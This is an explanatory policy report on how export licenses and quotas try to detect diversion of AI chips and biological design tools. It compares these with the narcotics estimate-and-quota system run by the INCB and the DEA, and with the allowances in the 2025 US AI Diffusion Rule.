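# Monitoring the diversion of AI chips and biological design tools through licenses and quotas

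## How licenses and quotas are meant to reveal diversion

Export controls are laws that restrict the sale of goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign buyers. Many controlled items are dual-use, meaning they have civilian uses as well as military or otherwise harmful ones. A flat ban would cut off hospitals, universities and ordinary companies along with the buyers that worry governments, so governments mostly allow the trade under supervision. They can require an export license, which is government permission for a particular export and usually names the buyer, the quantity and the use. They can also set a quota, which limits how much companies may make, export or receive in a period. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses exports of dual-use goods.

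Licenses and quotas both serve to prevent diversion, the movement of a lawfully made or sold item to a user, place or purpose that the rules do not allow. Diversion usually starts with a legal sale. A distributor may buy servers openly and break the law only when it sends them to a customer unknown to the manufacturer. Its purchase paperwork is correct, so officials need another way to detect diversion.

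### AI chips and biological design tools

AI accelerators, or AI chips, are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the future of AI, explains that most of these calculations can run side by side, so chips designed for parallel work do them far more efficiently than traditional processors. Nvidia, an American company, sells the best-known AI chips, including the H100.

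US officials worry chiefly about the Chinese military. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also worry about terrorist groups and small pariah states. They compare chips to uranium and want governments to know reliably where the high-end ones are, a goal they call "compute security". Chips are easier to control this way than the other ingredients of AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold, that its power is easy to measure, and that very few companies can make one. Data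 and algorithms have none of these properties. They also list diversion and evasion among the problems that chip controls encourage.

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data that help predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological material. They include AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes into which proteins fold, and RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins. Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* that accurate prediction reduces the laboratory work needed to develop a biological agent, whether a vaccine or a pathogen. They also warn that design tools might help someone create a pathogen that is more transmissible or virulent than known ones, or that evades the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders. As of late 2023, they knew of no public record of anyone causing harm with such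 a tool, and they expected the risk to come first from well-resourced groups such as state weapons programs.

Limits on chips do little to control biological design tools. RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, took four weeks to train on eight chips of an older type, which Moulange and colleagues priced at about $10,000. Nobody policing a chip quota would notice a purchase that small. A quota on the tools themselves would have nothing to count, because anyone can copy the finished software without reducing the owner's stock.

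### Measuring a chip

Officials who want to limit chips need a unit, and the number of boxes is a poor one when a single new chip can do the work of several old ones. US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined in 2023 as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step computes A × B + C, an operation that neural networks repeat many times. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets usually count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. In practice, TPP is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. Including the bit length puts chips on one scale whether their makers quote 8-bit or 16-bit speeds. If a chip works at several bit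 lengths, its TPP is the highest value that any of them gives.

For the H100, Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. BIS counts only dense calculations, without the shortcut, and this halves the figure to about 989. The result is

989 × 16 ≈ 15,824.

The 8-bit speed gives nearly the same TPP, since 1,979 trillion dense operations per second times 8 bits is 15,832. The main threshold in the 2023 rule is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. BIS also controls some chips below 4,800 if their performance is high relative to their silicon area.

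Analysts adding up the computing power of many chips often prefer a more tangible unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses it as a number of H100s. *AI Chip Sales*, a data set from the research organization Epoch AI, calculates H100e by multiplying the number of chips by the ratio of the chip's peak dense 8-bit speed to the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Ratios based on TPP can differ somewhat.

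A quota that counts chips allows more computing power each time a faster model comes out. A limit of 50,000 chips, for example, allows 50,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) if buyers order H100s and 115,000 H100e if they order TPUv7s. Setting the limit in H100e would keep the allowed computing power constant.

### US chip controls since October 2022

The United States first imposed broad restrictions on advanced chips for China in October 2022. A year later, according to Reuters's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, it tightened them to cover chips designed to fall just below the thresholds, and extended them to countries in the Middle East and to companies abroad with headquarters in China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide license requirement that included chip allowances for many countries. The Trump administration announced in May, days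 before the rule was to take effect, that it would not enforce it.

In late 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which is more advanced than the H100 but no longer the company's best chip. BIS has issued licenses for these sales case by case since spring 2026. Data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee show approvals for nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026.

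Companies in countries such as Singapore could still buy advanced chips without a license and rent computing power to Chinese firms. A November 2026 rule formally replaced the Diffusion Rule. It added license requirements for five countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and restricted chip sales to data centers outside the United States that supply large amounts of computing power to firms headquartered in China.

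### How an export license works

According to the National Law Review, whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item's classification under the rules, the destination country, the end user and other parties involved, and the end use. The end user is whoever finally holds or uses the item. A chip that needs no license for one country may be almost impossible to license for another.

If a license is necessary, the exporter applies and describes the sale. How much it must disclose varies, and the terms for selling H200s and comparable chips to China are at the demanding end. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the applicant must

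- report how many units of the product it has shipped to customers in the United States, and certify that the exports will not delay American orders;
- set out the physical security at the receiving facility and the know-your-customer (KYC) checks the recipient will make, meaning its inquiries into who its own customers are, who owns them and what they will do with the product;
- list any remote users located in, or belonging to a parent company in, eight places that include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea;
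- have an independent American laboratory test a sample from every shipment, to confirm that the chips are what the application describes.

BIS officials then decide, usually starting from a presumption of approval or denial that depends on the destination. An applicant facing a presumption of denial has to overcome it. Until January 2026 BIS presumed denial for H200s bound for China, and it still does for applicants who do not supply the certifications. An approved license can carry conditions on where the goods go and how the buyer uses them.

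The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) monitors whether buyers keep to those conditions through end-use checks, which are visits or other inquiries to confirm that an exported item's location, user and use match its license. A pre-license check takes place before the licensing decision and covers whether the buyer exists, whether its business fits the order and whether it looks like a reliable recipient. A post-shipment verification takes place after delivery and covers the goods. Export control officers stationed abroad do much of this work. A 2024 BIS list shows nine such posts worldwide, two of them in Beijing and one in Singapore.

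### What a monitor can compare

Each license covers a particular transaction, so an official can approve many licenses that each look reasonable without anyone checking the total. A quota limits that total, whoever the buyers are. Governments can combine the two, as BIS did in January 2026. Every H200 sale to China needs a license, and total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States.

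These instruments let a monitor make three comparisons. The easiest is between the quantity shipped and the quota. It requires only export records, so a clerk can do it from the office, and it covers every declared shipment. It misses goods that leave the country undeclared and goods that reach the buyer through a third country where nobody counts them against the quota.

Comparing the number of chips shipped with the number found on site reveals more but takes far more work, because someone has to go to the data center and count them. Counting is feasible because chips stay in their racks for years, unlike drugs, which are gone once consumed. Location verification, a technical means of confirming roughly where a chip is after its sale, could in principle do part of this work without a visit.

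The record of actual visits is not encouraging. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined checks connected with Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Specialists choose which shipments to check, largely by searching millions of shipping records by hand. Officers then visit and recommend a rating. Of 676 checks, 544 were rated "favorable", meaning the buyer was complying, and 38 "unfavorable", which covers diversion, unauthorized use and other violations. The other 94 were "unverified", meaning the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused to cooperate or could not be found.

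Those numbers are not a diversion rate, because BIS chooses to check shipments that already look risky. The 94 unverified checks are more informative. In about one check in seven, the officer could not determine whether the goods were where they should have been, and follow-up was inconsistent. One company supposedly based in Hong Kong never answered the request for a check and had no premises there. The officer recommended adding it to BIS's public list of unverified parties, but BIS did not add it.

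The auditors also found that BIS checks less than 1% of the items exported each year. Suppose a smuggler spreads an order across ten shell companies, each with an independent 1% chance of a visit. The chance that at least one gets a visit is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or a little under 10%. Good targeting improves those odds, but the auditors found that specialists used differing methods to choose their targets and kept no record of those methods. The audit concerned Russia and Belarus, so its figures may not apply exactly to chips for China, though the same office runs the checks for both.

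The remaining comparison is between the declared buyer and the actual user. It matters most when the goods never move. A data center may buy 1,000 chips, keep them all in the declared building, and rent their computing power over the internet to a firm that could not have bought them. An on-site count would match the license. Finding the discrepancy would require checking who is logging in, through know-your-customer checks or the operator's records. The operator is usually best placed to do this, but it earns money from the customer.

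### The surplus-quota problem

Because the comparison with the quota is the cheapest, it is tempting to lean on it. Its weakness takes only a few lines to derive. Let S be the quantity shipped, L the quantity that goes to lawful use and D the quantity diverted. Everything shipped ends up in one place or the other, so

S = L + D.

An alarm sounds only when shipments exceed the quota Q:

L + D > Q, which is the same as D > Q − L.

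Diversion therefore goes undetected if it is no more than Q − L. This is the surplus quota, the part of the quota beyond what lawful users need.

If a country had a quota of 50,000 chips but its lawful users needed only 30,000, sellers could ship the full quota and 20,000 chips, or 40% of the total, could go on to forbidden buyers. Export records would show the country exactly at its limit. Shipments would exceed the quota only when a 20,001st chip was diverted.

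A lower quota shrinks the surplus, but a quota below real need blocks lawful purchases. If the same country gets a quota of 20,000, its lawful users go 10,000 chips short even when nobody diverts any, and an honest company ordering the 20,001st chip hits the limit just as a smuggler would. Diverters can still compete with lawful buyers for the chips that arrive, and scarcity may let them charge more.

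| Quota | Lawful need | Shipped | Diverted | Reaches lawful users | Quota exceeded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 30,000 | No |
| 50,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | No |
| 50,000 | 30,000 | 50,001 | 20,001 | 30,000 | Yes |
| 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | No |
| 20,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | No |
| 20,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | No |

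In the fourth row, the quota exactly matches need, so there is no surplus, yet 5,000 chips still go missing without any breach of the total. Lawful users bear the loss, and officials learn of it only if those users complain of a shortage and someone asks where the chips went. An on-site count would catch both this case and the 20,000 chips missing in the second row, because it compares deliveries with the chips physically present and does not depend on Q.

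In practice, nobody knows L. Officials work from a legitimate-use estimate, an official or company figure for how much of an item lawful users need. If they set the quota equal to this estimate, the surplus is the amount by which the estimate is too high. In the example, a 10% overestimate leaves room for 3,000 diverted chips. Any margin officials add to avoid shortages for lawful users increases the surplus by the same amount. Buyers and sellers have the best information about need, but both benefit from a high estimate.

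This problem is worse for some goods than for others. A hospital's need for morphine depends partly on how many patients it has, so an outsider can check its claim. A company's need for AI chips is much harder to estimate, because the company could usually use twice as many.

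## Narcotic drugs: the longest-running system of estimates and quotas

Doctors rely on opioids such as morphine, oxycodone and fentanyl to treat severe pain, but these drugs are addictive and an overdose can kill. Governments therefore want factories to make enough for patients and little more, which means estimating medical need in advance. The legal introduction to the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* traces this practice to a 1931 treaty that required states to report statistics and estimate their own requirements. The treaties of that period left each government to deal with the people who made, sold or used drugs on its territory. Much of that division of work survives today, with an international body supervising governments, and governments supervising companies, pharmacies and doctors.

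### The Single Convention

The present system rests on the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs* (1961), which nearly every country has joined. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of 13 independent experts based in Vienna, administers it. The system runs on a yearly cycle:

1. Each government sends the Board an estimate, drug by drug, of how much its country will consume for medicine and science, how much its factories will use to make other drugs, and how much it will hold in stock at the end of the year. If a government sends nothing, the Board makes the estimate itself. A government that runs short can file a supplementary estimate, with an explanation.
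2. The estimates then limit supply. What a country manufactures and imports in a year may not exceed what it consumes, uses to make other drugs, exports and adds to its stocks. Apart from exports, each of these counts only up to the estimate.
3. Each international shipment needs two permits. The importer's government issues an import authorization, and the exporter's government must see it before issuing an export authorization. A copy of the export authorization goes to the importing government, which returns it with a note of the quantity that arrived.
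4. Governments report their imports and exports every quarter, and their manufacture, consumption, stocks and seizures every year.
5. The Board compares these reports with the estimates and with each other. If a country has exceeded its limit, the Board deducts the remaining excess from the next year's allowance. If exporters have together sent a country more than its estimates allow, the Board can notify them, and they must stop further shipments of that drug for the year. They may resume if the country files a supplementary estimate, or if they judge a shipment essential for treating the sick.

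Suppose a country estimates that it needs 500 kg of morphine, and three exporting countries each ship it 200 kg. Each exporter knows only about its own shipment, which looks reasonable, but the Board can see that the total is 100 kg over the estimate. The permits also protect against forged import authorizations, because the importing government receives a copy of the export permit and can raise the alarm if it never approved the shipment. Governments can now exchange these permits electronically through a system called I2ES, which, Dawn reports, removes the need for physical documents.

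According to UN News (2026), the Board's latest annual report credits the system with keeping the diversion of lawfully made narcotic drugs into illicit markets "very low". The Board runs the system it is assessing and relies on figures that governments supply, but the claim is plausible for trade between countries, where two governments record every lawful shipment.

The claim is weaker for diversion inside a country. Under the convention, a drug counts as "consumed" once a supplier has delivered it to a pharmacy, hospital or laboratory. If a pharmacy then sells the pills to a dealer, the national accounts still balance, because the pills were already counted as consumed. Each government is responsible for preventing that kind of diversion.

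### How the United States sets its quotas

In the United States, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), part of the Justice Department, does this job. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin, and Schedule II is for medicines with a high potential for abuse, including oxycodone and fentanyl. With few exceptions, anyone who makes, distributes, prescribes or dispenses these drugs must register with DEA. A transaction outside this "closed system" of registered parties counts as diversion.

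The fullest official account of how DEA ran the system during the opioid crisis is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019). It describes three kinds of quota for drugs in Schedules I and II:

- the aggregate production quota, the most of a drug that all American manufacturers together may make in a year;
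- the individual manufacturing quota, the amount that one company may make in bulk;
- the procurement quota, the amount that a company may obtain to turn into tablets or other finished products.

A bulk producer of oxycodone powder therefore needs a manufacturing quota, and a company that presses the powder into tablets needs a procurement quota. The same DEA office sets these quotas and prepares the country's estimates for the United Nations.

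To set the aggregate quota, DEA must estimate legitimate need. Its regulations direct it to consider stocks of the drug, the procurement quotas that companies have requested, how much manufacturers sold or otherwise disposed of in the current year and the previous two, and the trend in those amounts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, supplies a forecast of medical use. A US attorney's statement in East Texas Radio's *East Texas U.S. Attorney Supports Justice Department's Opioid Reduction Plan* (2018) lists two more inputs, past quotas and retail consumption estimated from prescriptions dispensed.

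### When prescriptions count as proof of need

Almost all of these inputs measure sales, directly or indirectly, and sales include pills that reach the wrong people. A patient might visit three doctors and collect three prescriptions for the same pain, a practice known as doctor shopping. The pharmacy fills all three and reorders from its distributor, which reorders from the manufacturer. The manufacturer's sales rise, so it asks DEA for a larger quota and can support the request with genuine invoices. DEA cannot distinguish the extra pills from medical demand in these sales figures.

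Suppose patients need 100 kg of a drug and another 20 kg is diverted through bad prescriptions, so recorded sales are 120 kg. If officials treat all 120 kg as need and allow 5% for growth, next year's quota is 126 kg. Unless real need has grown too, that is 26 kg more than patients need, enough for all of last year's diversion and 6 kg more. If those 6 kg are also diverted, officials will calculate the next quota from 126 kg, so the error can keep growing without anyone exceeding a quota or falsifying a sales record.

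Something similar happened with oxycodone. In 1996 Purdue Pharma released OxyContin, a slow-release oxycodone tablet that users could crush to get the whole dose at once. Between 1997 and 2002, OxyContin prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 a year to about 6.2 million. DEA granted Purdue's first quota request, then noticed sales growing steeply, demanded more justification and set lower quotas in 2002. It told congressional auditors that it was hard to find a level that supplied patients while limiting abuse. It let the quota rise in the following years.

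The table shows the aggregate quota for oxycodone. The figures to 2018 come from the inspector general's review, and the 2026 figure is from DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026).

| Year | Oxycodone quota (kg) | Multiple of 2002 quota |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 34,482 | 1.0 |
| 2013 | 153,750 | 4.5 |
| 2016 | 139,150 | 4.0 |
| 2017 | 101,500 | 2.9 |
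| 2018 | 95,692 | 2.8 |
| 2026 | 50,238 | 1.5 |

The quota rose by 346% from 2002 to 2013. DEA had deliberately kept the 2002 quota low, but the increase would be large from any baseline. Over roughly the same period, the death rate from opioid overdoses rose from nearly 3 per 100,000 people in 2000 to 15 in 2017.

The quota did not cause all of those deaths. It permitted production but did not create the demand. Aggressive marketing did much to inflate demand, as did "pill mills", clinics that handed out painkillers without a medical reason. After about 2010, heroin and then illicit fentanyl drove much of the increase, and no production quota covers drugs from illegal laboratories. Prescription pills still mattered to that later wave. According to the National Institute on Drug Abuse, nearly 80% of people who began abusing illicit opioids in the 2000s had started with a prescription opioid.

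### What DEA could see in its own data

DEA had more detailed data than national totals. Since the late 1970s it has required manufacturers and distributors to report their stocks, purchases and sales of the most tightly controlled drugs to a database, the Automated Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS). About 1,100 companies reported to it at the time of the inspector general's review. Analysts can use ARCOS to follow a drug from factory to distributor to an individual pharmacy.

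In 2018 the House Energy and Commerce Committee reported, using DEA's shipment data, that distributors had sent 20.8 million hydrocodone and oxycodone pills to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, between 2006 and 2016. Williamson has about 3,000 people, so that is roughly 630 pills a year for every resident. Averaged over surrounding Mingo County, with about 27,000 people, it is about 70 a year per person.

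DEA was slow to act on such patterns, and the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found several reasons. Some companies reported monthly and others quarterly, and DEA waited for a full year of data before analyzing it and choosing targets. Officials told the reviewers that a problem emerging in 2018 would not show up until sometime in 2019. The data also had gaps, because companies did not have to report benzodiazepines, sedatives that are especially dangerous in combination with opioids, or some opioids in the less restricted schedules, such as tramadol.

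ARCOS also does not track drugs after they reach a pharmacy or clinic. State databases called prescription drug monitoring programs record which doctor prescribed what to whom, but some states limited or refused access to federal investigators. DEA could see that a pharmacy was buying an extraordinary number of pills, but it needed other evidence to show that the prescriptions behind them were bad.

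Federal rules also require manufacturers and distributors to report suspicious orders to DEA, meaning orders that are unusual in size or frequency or that depart from a customer's normal pattern. DEA created a central database for these reports in 2008, which one DEA manager called a "joke". When the reviewers examined it, it held reports from only eight of about 1,400 companies. The rest had sent theirs to local field offices, as the regulation required, and staff there could not find them.

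Enforcement weakened as well. An immediate suspension order, DEA's strongest administrative tool, stops a doctor, pharmacy or company from handling controlled drugs. DEA issued 59 in fiscal year 2011 and five in fiscal year 2015. Part of the drop occurred because two large operations against Florida clinics had raised the earlier numbers. But DEA lawyers also became more cautious after a federal judge criticized the agency's evidence in 2012, and investigators were reluctant to bring them cases.

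### Estimating diversion since 2018

DEA began correcting the quotas before Congress changed the law. Its regulations already allowed the administrator to weigh "any relevant factor", and the acting administrator, Chuck Rosenberg, used that power to cut most opioid quotas by about 25% for 2017. In July 2018 a new DEA regulation explicitly listed diversion among the factors.

The SUPPORT Act of October 2018, a broad law on the opioid crisis, made this a duty for five drugs: fentanyl, oxycodone, hydrocodone, oxymorphone and hydromorphone. Each year DEA must estimate how much of each is diverted in the United States. It must consider reliable information on overdose deaths, abuse and the overall effect on public health, and make "appropriate" reductions from the quota it would otherwise have set. The law leaves the size of the reduction to DEA.

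For 2026, DEA explained its method in a proposal in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. It asked state monitoring programs how many patients had prescriptions that showed at least one of three "red flags":

- the patient received opioids from three or more prescribers within 90 days;
- the daily dose exceeded the equivalent of 240 milligrams of morphine;
- the patient paid entirely in cash, without an insurance claim.

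Thirty-one states and three territories answered, covering about 34% of the US population by DEA's count. DEA forecast the share of people who would receive a red-flag prescription in 2026 and multiplied it by forecast national sales of the drug, using data it buys from IQVIA, a health data company. It then added the thefts and losses that companies and pharmacies had reported, along with a large quantity of oxycodone that inspectors found missing from one manufacturer. For oxycodone the sum was

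302,819 g + 43,978 g = 346,797 g,

or about 347 kg. The next table sets the estimates for all five drugs beside the final 2026 quotas.

| Drug | Red-flag estimate (g) | Theft and loss (g) | Total diversion (g) | 2026 quota (g) | Diversion as share of quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxycodone | 302,819 | 43,978 | 346,797 | 50,237,652 | 0.69% |
| Hydrocodone | 124,656 | 18,765 | 143,421 | 26,978,077 | 0.53% |
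| Hydromorphone | 477 | 1,653 | 2,130 | 1,949,378 | 0.11% |
| Oxymorphone | 0 | 97 | 97 | 464,367 | 0.02% |
| Fentanyl | 27 | 78 | 105 | 731,236 | 0.01% |

These shares are small, and the red-flag part may be too low. The notice describes the multiplier in one place as a share of the population and in another as a share of patients. If it is a share of the population, the formula understates the quantity involved. Suppose 10% of residents receive an opioid prescription and 1% receive a red-flag one. Red-flag patients are then a tenth of all opioid patients, but the formula assigns them only a hundredth of sales. Patients on very high doses also use more than the average patient. The quantity dispensed under each red flag, which the states reported, would have been a more direct measure.

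Other features raise the estimate. People who commented on the proposal noted that a patient may see three prescribers because a doctor retired or because several specialists are treating one illness, and may pay cash after losing insurance. DEA replied that, in its experience, such cases are too few to matter much, but it gave no figures. It concedes that red flags do not prove diversion without further investigation.

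The published calculation also has no term for overdose deaths, although the law requires DEA to consider them. DEA was late in requesting data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the estimates did not change between the proposal and the final order. The 2026 documents do not give the quotas DEA would have set without considering diversion, so an outsider cannot check how much it deducted.

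Estimated diversion can explain only a small part of the recent cuts. The oxycodone quota fell by more than 6% for 2026 (Anson, 2026, *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move*), while DEA's estimate of diverted oxycodone is under 1% of the quota. Falling prescriptions had a larger influence. DEA found that medical use of seven opioids dropped by an average of 10.56% between 2023 and 2024, and it expected the decline to continue. The quota still follows sales, as it did in the 2000s, but sales are now falling.

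### The objection from patients and hospitals

A quota that follows falling sales can also end up too low. Sales records do not include prescriptions that pharmacies could not fill or that nervous doctors never wrote. If patients go without for either reason, recorded use declines, which can justify a smaller quota the next year. Pat Anson, who writes for a news site for pain patients, similarly points out in *DEA Plans Minor Cuts in Opioid Supply in 2027* (2026) that the FDA forecasts medical usage, which can fall while the need for pain relief stays the same.

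This objection dates back to the first quotas DEA prepared under the SUPPORT Act. DEA (2019) proposed cutting the quotas for fentanyl by 31%, hydrocodone by 19% and oxymorphone by 55% in one year. The American Hospital Association (AHA) warned that such cuts would worsen shortages of injectable opioids, which hospitals use in surgery and emergencies. Premier (2025), which buys supplies for hospitals, raised the same concern about the 2026 quotas.

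DEA received 5,044 comments on the 2026 proposal. Many came from patients with chronic pain who had gone from pharmacy to pharmacy to fill a legal prescription. Some warned that such patients would turn to illegal fentanyl. DEA answered that the FDA listed no nationwide shortage of oxycodone or hydrocodone products, and that shortages can arise from manufacturing faults, supply-chain problems or a company's decision to stop making a product. Injectables were on the FDA's shortage list, but DEA said that they use less than 5% of the relevant quotas, so a shortage does not usually require a larger total quota.

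That answer is partly convincing. Patients can find their pharmacy out of stock even when the national quota is ample. Commenters themselves described one cause: since the legal settlements over the opioid crisis, distributors have limited how much pharmacies can order, and pharmacies fear that a larger order will look suspicious and lead their supplier to drop them. Raising the aggregate quota would not remove those limits.

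DEA declared in its 2026 order that the opioid quotas were sufficient for all legitimate needs. But later that year hospitals ran short of injectable hydromorphone, a strong opioid, partly because exports had risen by 142%. Anson reports that DEA let manufacturers make more in the final months of 2026, and that in November it proposed raising the hydromorphone quota by 20.8% for 2027. It proposed cutting the oxycodone quota by only 0.81% and the hydrocodone quota by 0.50%, although the FDA had forecast an average fall of 9.68% in medical use of Schedule II opioids.

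DEA can thus correct a quota during the year, but manufacturers may need up to six months to adjust their production, so the law requires final quotas by December 1. DEA published the 2026 quotas 35 days late, and it is accepting comments on the 2027 quotas until December 10, 2026, nine days after the deadline for setting them.

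## The US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025: a chip allowance for each country

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It gave the same chip allowance to every country that was neither a close US ally nor under a US arms embargo. India and Malta, for example, could each import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s under license over three years. Narcotics quotas are based on each government's estimate of what its patients need, but the rule used no such estimates.

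Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule, so there is no record of how the allowances would have worked in practice.

### Three groups of countries

The rule required a license to send an advanced AI chip anywhere in the world. It also introduced a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful AI models. BIS treated chip sales differently depending on the destination and where the buyer and its parent company had their headquarters.

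- Allied countries were the United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS picked countries whose governments had taken steps against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Their companies could keep buying chips at home or in another allied country without a license, after certifying that they would not pass the chips to anyone outside the group.
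- Embargoed countries were those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, along with Macau. BIS kept its existing restrictions on them and presumed that it would deny applications.
- Middle-group countries were all the rest. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts their number at about 120. They included India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland, and also Poland and Portugal, which belong to both NATO and the European Union.

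### How a middle-group country could get chips

A company in Poland that wanted several thousand chips would normally apply for a license. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for Poland reached 790 million TPP, and would deny applications after that. Dividing by the H100's TPP gives the number of chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900.

The chip allowance was a single total for 2025 through 2027. BIS could raise a country's allowance by up to 100% if its government promised the US government that it would protect the chips in line with US security interests.

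A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license if the seller shipped to it directly and not through a distributor. The limit applied to the buyer's ultimate parent company, so a conglomerate could not claim it again for each subsidiary.

Data center companies that wanted more could ask BIS to vet them. A company that passed became a "national validated end user" and received its own allowance in each country where BIS had authorized it to operate. That allowance began at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and reached 5,064 million in 2027. It grew by the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026, and about 50,000 a quarter from then until the start of 2027.

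Companies from allied countries, such as the big American cloud providers, could apply to become "universal validated end users". One authorization would let them build data centers in any country outside the embargoed group. Their total computing power was not capped, but they could place no more than 25% of it in middle-group countries and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

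The table converts the allowances into H100s and into Google's newer TPUv7, which has about 2.3 times the computing power.

| Allowance | TPP (millions) | H100s | TPUv7s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 740 |
| Country, 2025–2027 | 790 | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| Country, with government assurances | 1,580 | 100,000 | 43,000 |
| Vetted company per country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 17,000 |
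| Vetted company per country, late 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 43,000 |
| Vetted company per country, early 2026 | 1,899 | 120,000 | 52,000 |
| Vetted company per country, late 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 117,000 |
| Vetted company per country, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 139,000 |

Because BIS set the limits in TPP rather than in number of chips, a country reaches its limit with fewer chips if the chips are faster. A country that bought only TPUv7s would reach its limit after about 22,000 chips, and one that bought only chips ten times as powerful as the H100 would reach it after 5,000.

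A fixed limit becomes tighter as AI developers build larger systems. In early 2025 a country's basic allowance was a quarter larger than a single vetted company's, but by 2027 it would have been less than a sixth as large.

### Where the numbers came from

BIS explained in a few sentences how it set the company allowances. It had studied how large a cluster, or group of linked chips, developers need to train the largest AI models, and how quickly those clusters were likely to grow. It then set the allowances about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the leading clusters.

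BIS did not publish that study, but the schedule implies some of its results. If each allowance matches the size of the leading cluster a year earlier, the allowance for early 2026 implies that BIS thought the leading cluster in early 2025 had 120,000 H100s, three times what a vetted company could have in one country at the time. By the same reasoning, BIS expected a leading cluster of about 320,000 H100s in early 2026.

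BIS states the country allowance of 790 million TPP several times in the rule but does not explain how it derived the figure. It wrote that the country allowances would reduce the risk of diversion and encourage companies to seek vetting, and that buyers could still develop any AI model "short of the frontier". It did not refer to population, industry, research or planned data centers in any of the countries.

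The figures themselves also suggest that BIS worked from the top down. If an H100 counts as 15,825 TPP, one more than the rounded value used above, the company allowances come out as exact multiples of 10,000 chips:

633,000,000 ÷ 15,825 = 40,000

5,064,000,000 ÷ 15,825 = 320,000.

The country allowance is very close to 50,000 H100s, and the small-order limit is very close to 1,700. BIS apparently chose round numbers of H100s and converted them to TPP. Estimates of local need are unlikely to have produced the same round number for more than a hundred countries.

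The allowances were therefore limits on how much computing power BIS wanted certain countries to have, not estimates of legitimate use. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the aim as keeping adversaries from the inputs to advanced AI and keeping most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. BIS's answer to countries that wanted the benefits of AI was that the rule put no new restrictions on using American models over the internet, so a Polish hospital could use the best ones without any chips in Poland. That would not have helped a company that wanted to train its own model or a government that wanted to keep sensitive data on its own machines.

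Setting the limit this way made it a poor means of detecting diversion. A small country whose lawful buyers needed only 5,000 H100s under ordinary licenses would have had 45,000 left in its quota, so many chips could have been diverted without reaching the limit. In a large economy, lawful demand alone might have used up the quota, so reaching the limit would not have shown where the chips had gone.

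### How BIS planned to track the allowances

BIS required sellers to include a purchase order or an equivalent contract with each application for an ordinary license. The order could be conditional on BIS approving the license. BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered, and licenses would usually last one year instead of the normal four. These conditions made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's allowance for chips it might never buy.

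The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would then add up the TPP it had licensed for each country and publish the totals. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) includes a "Country Allocation Dashboard", a table of each country's allowance and the TPP licensed so far. It is dated January 15, 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register, four months before companies had to comply.

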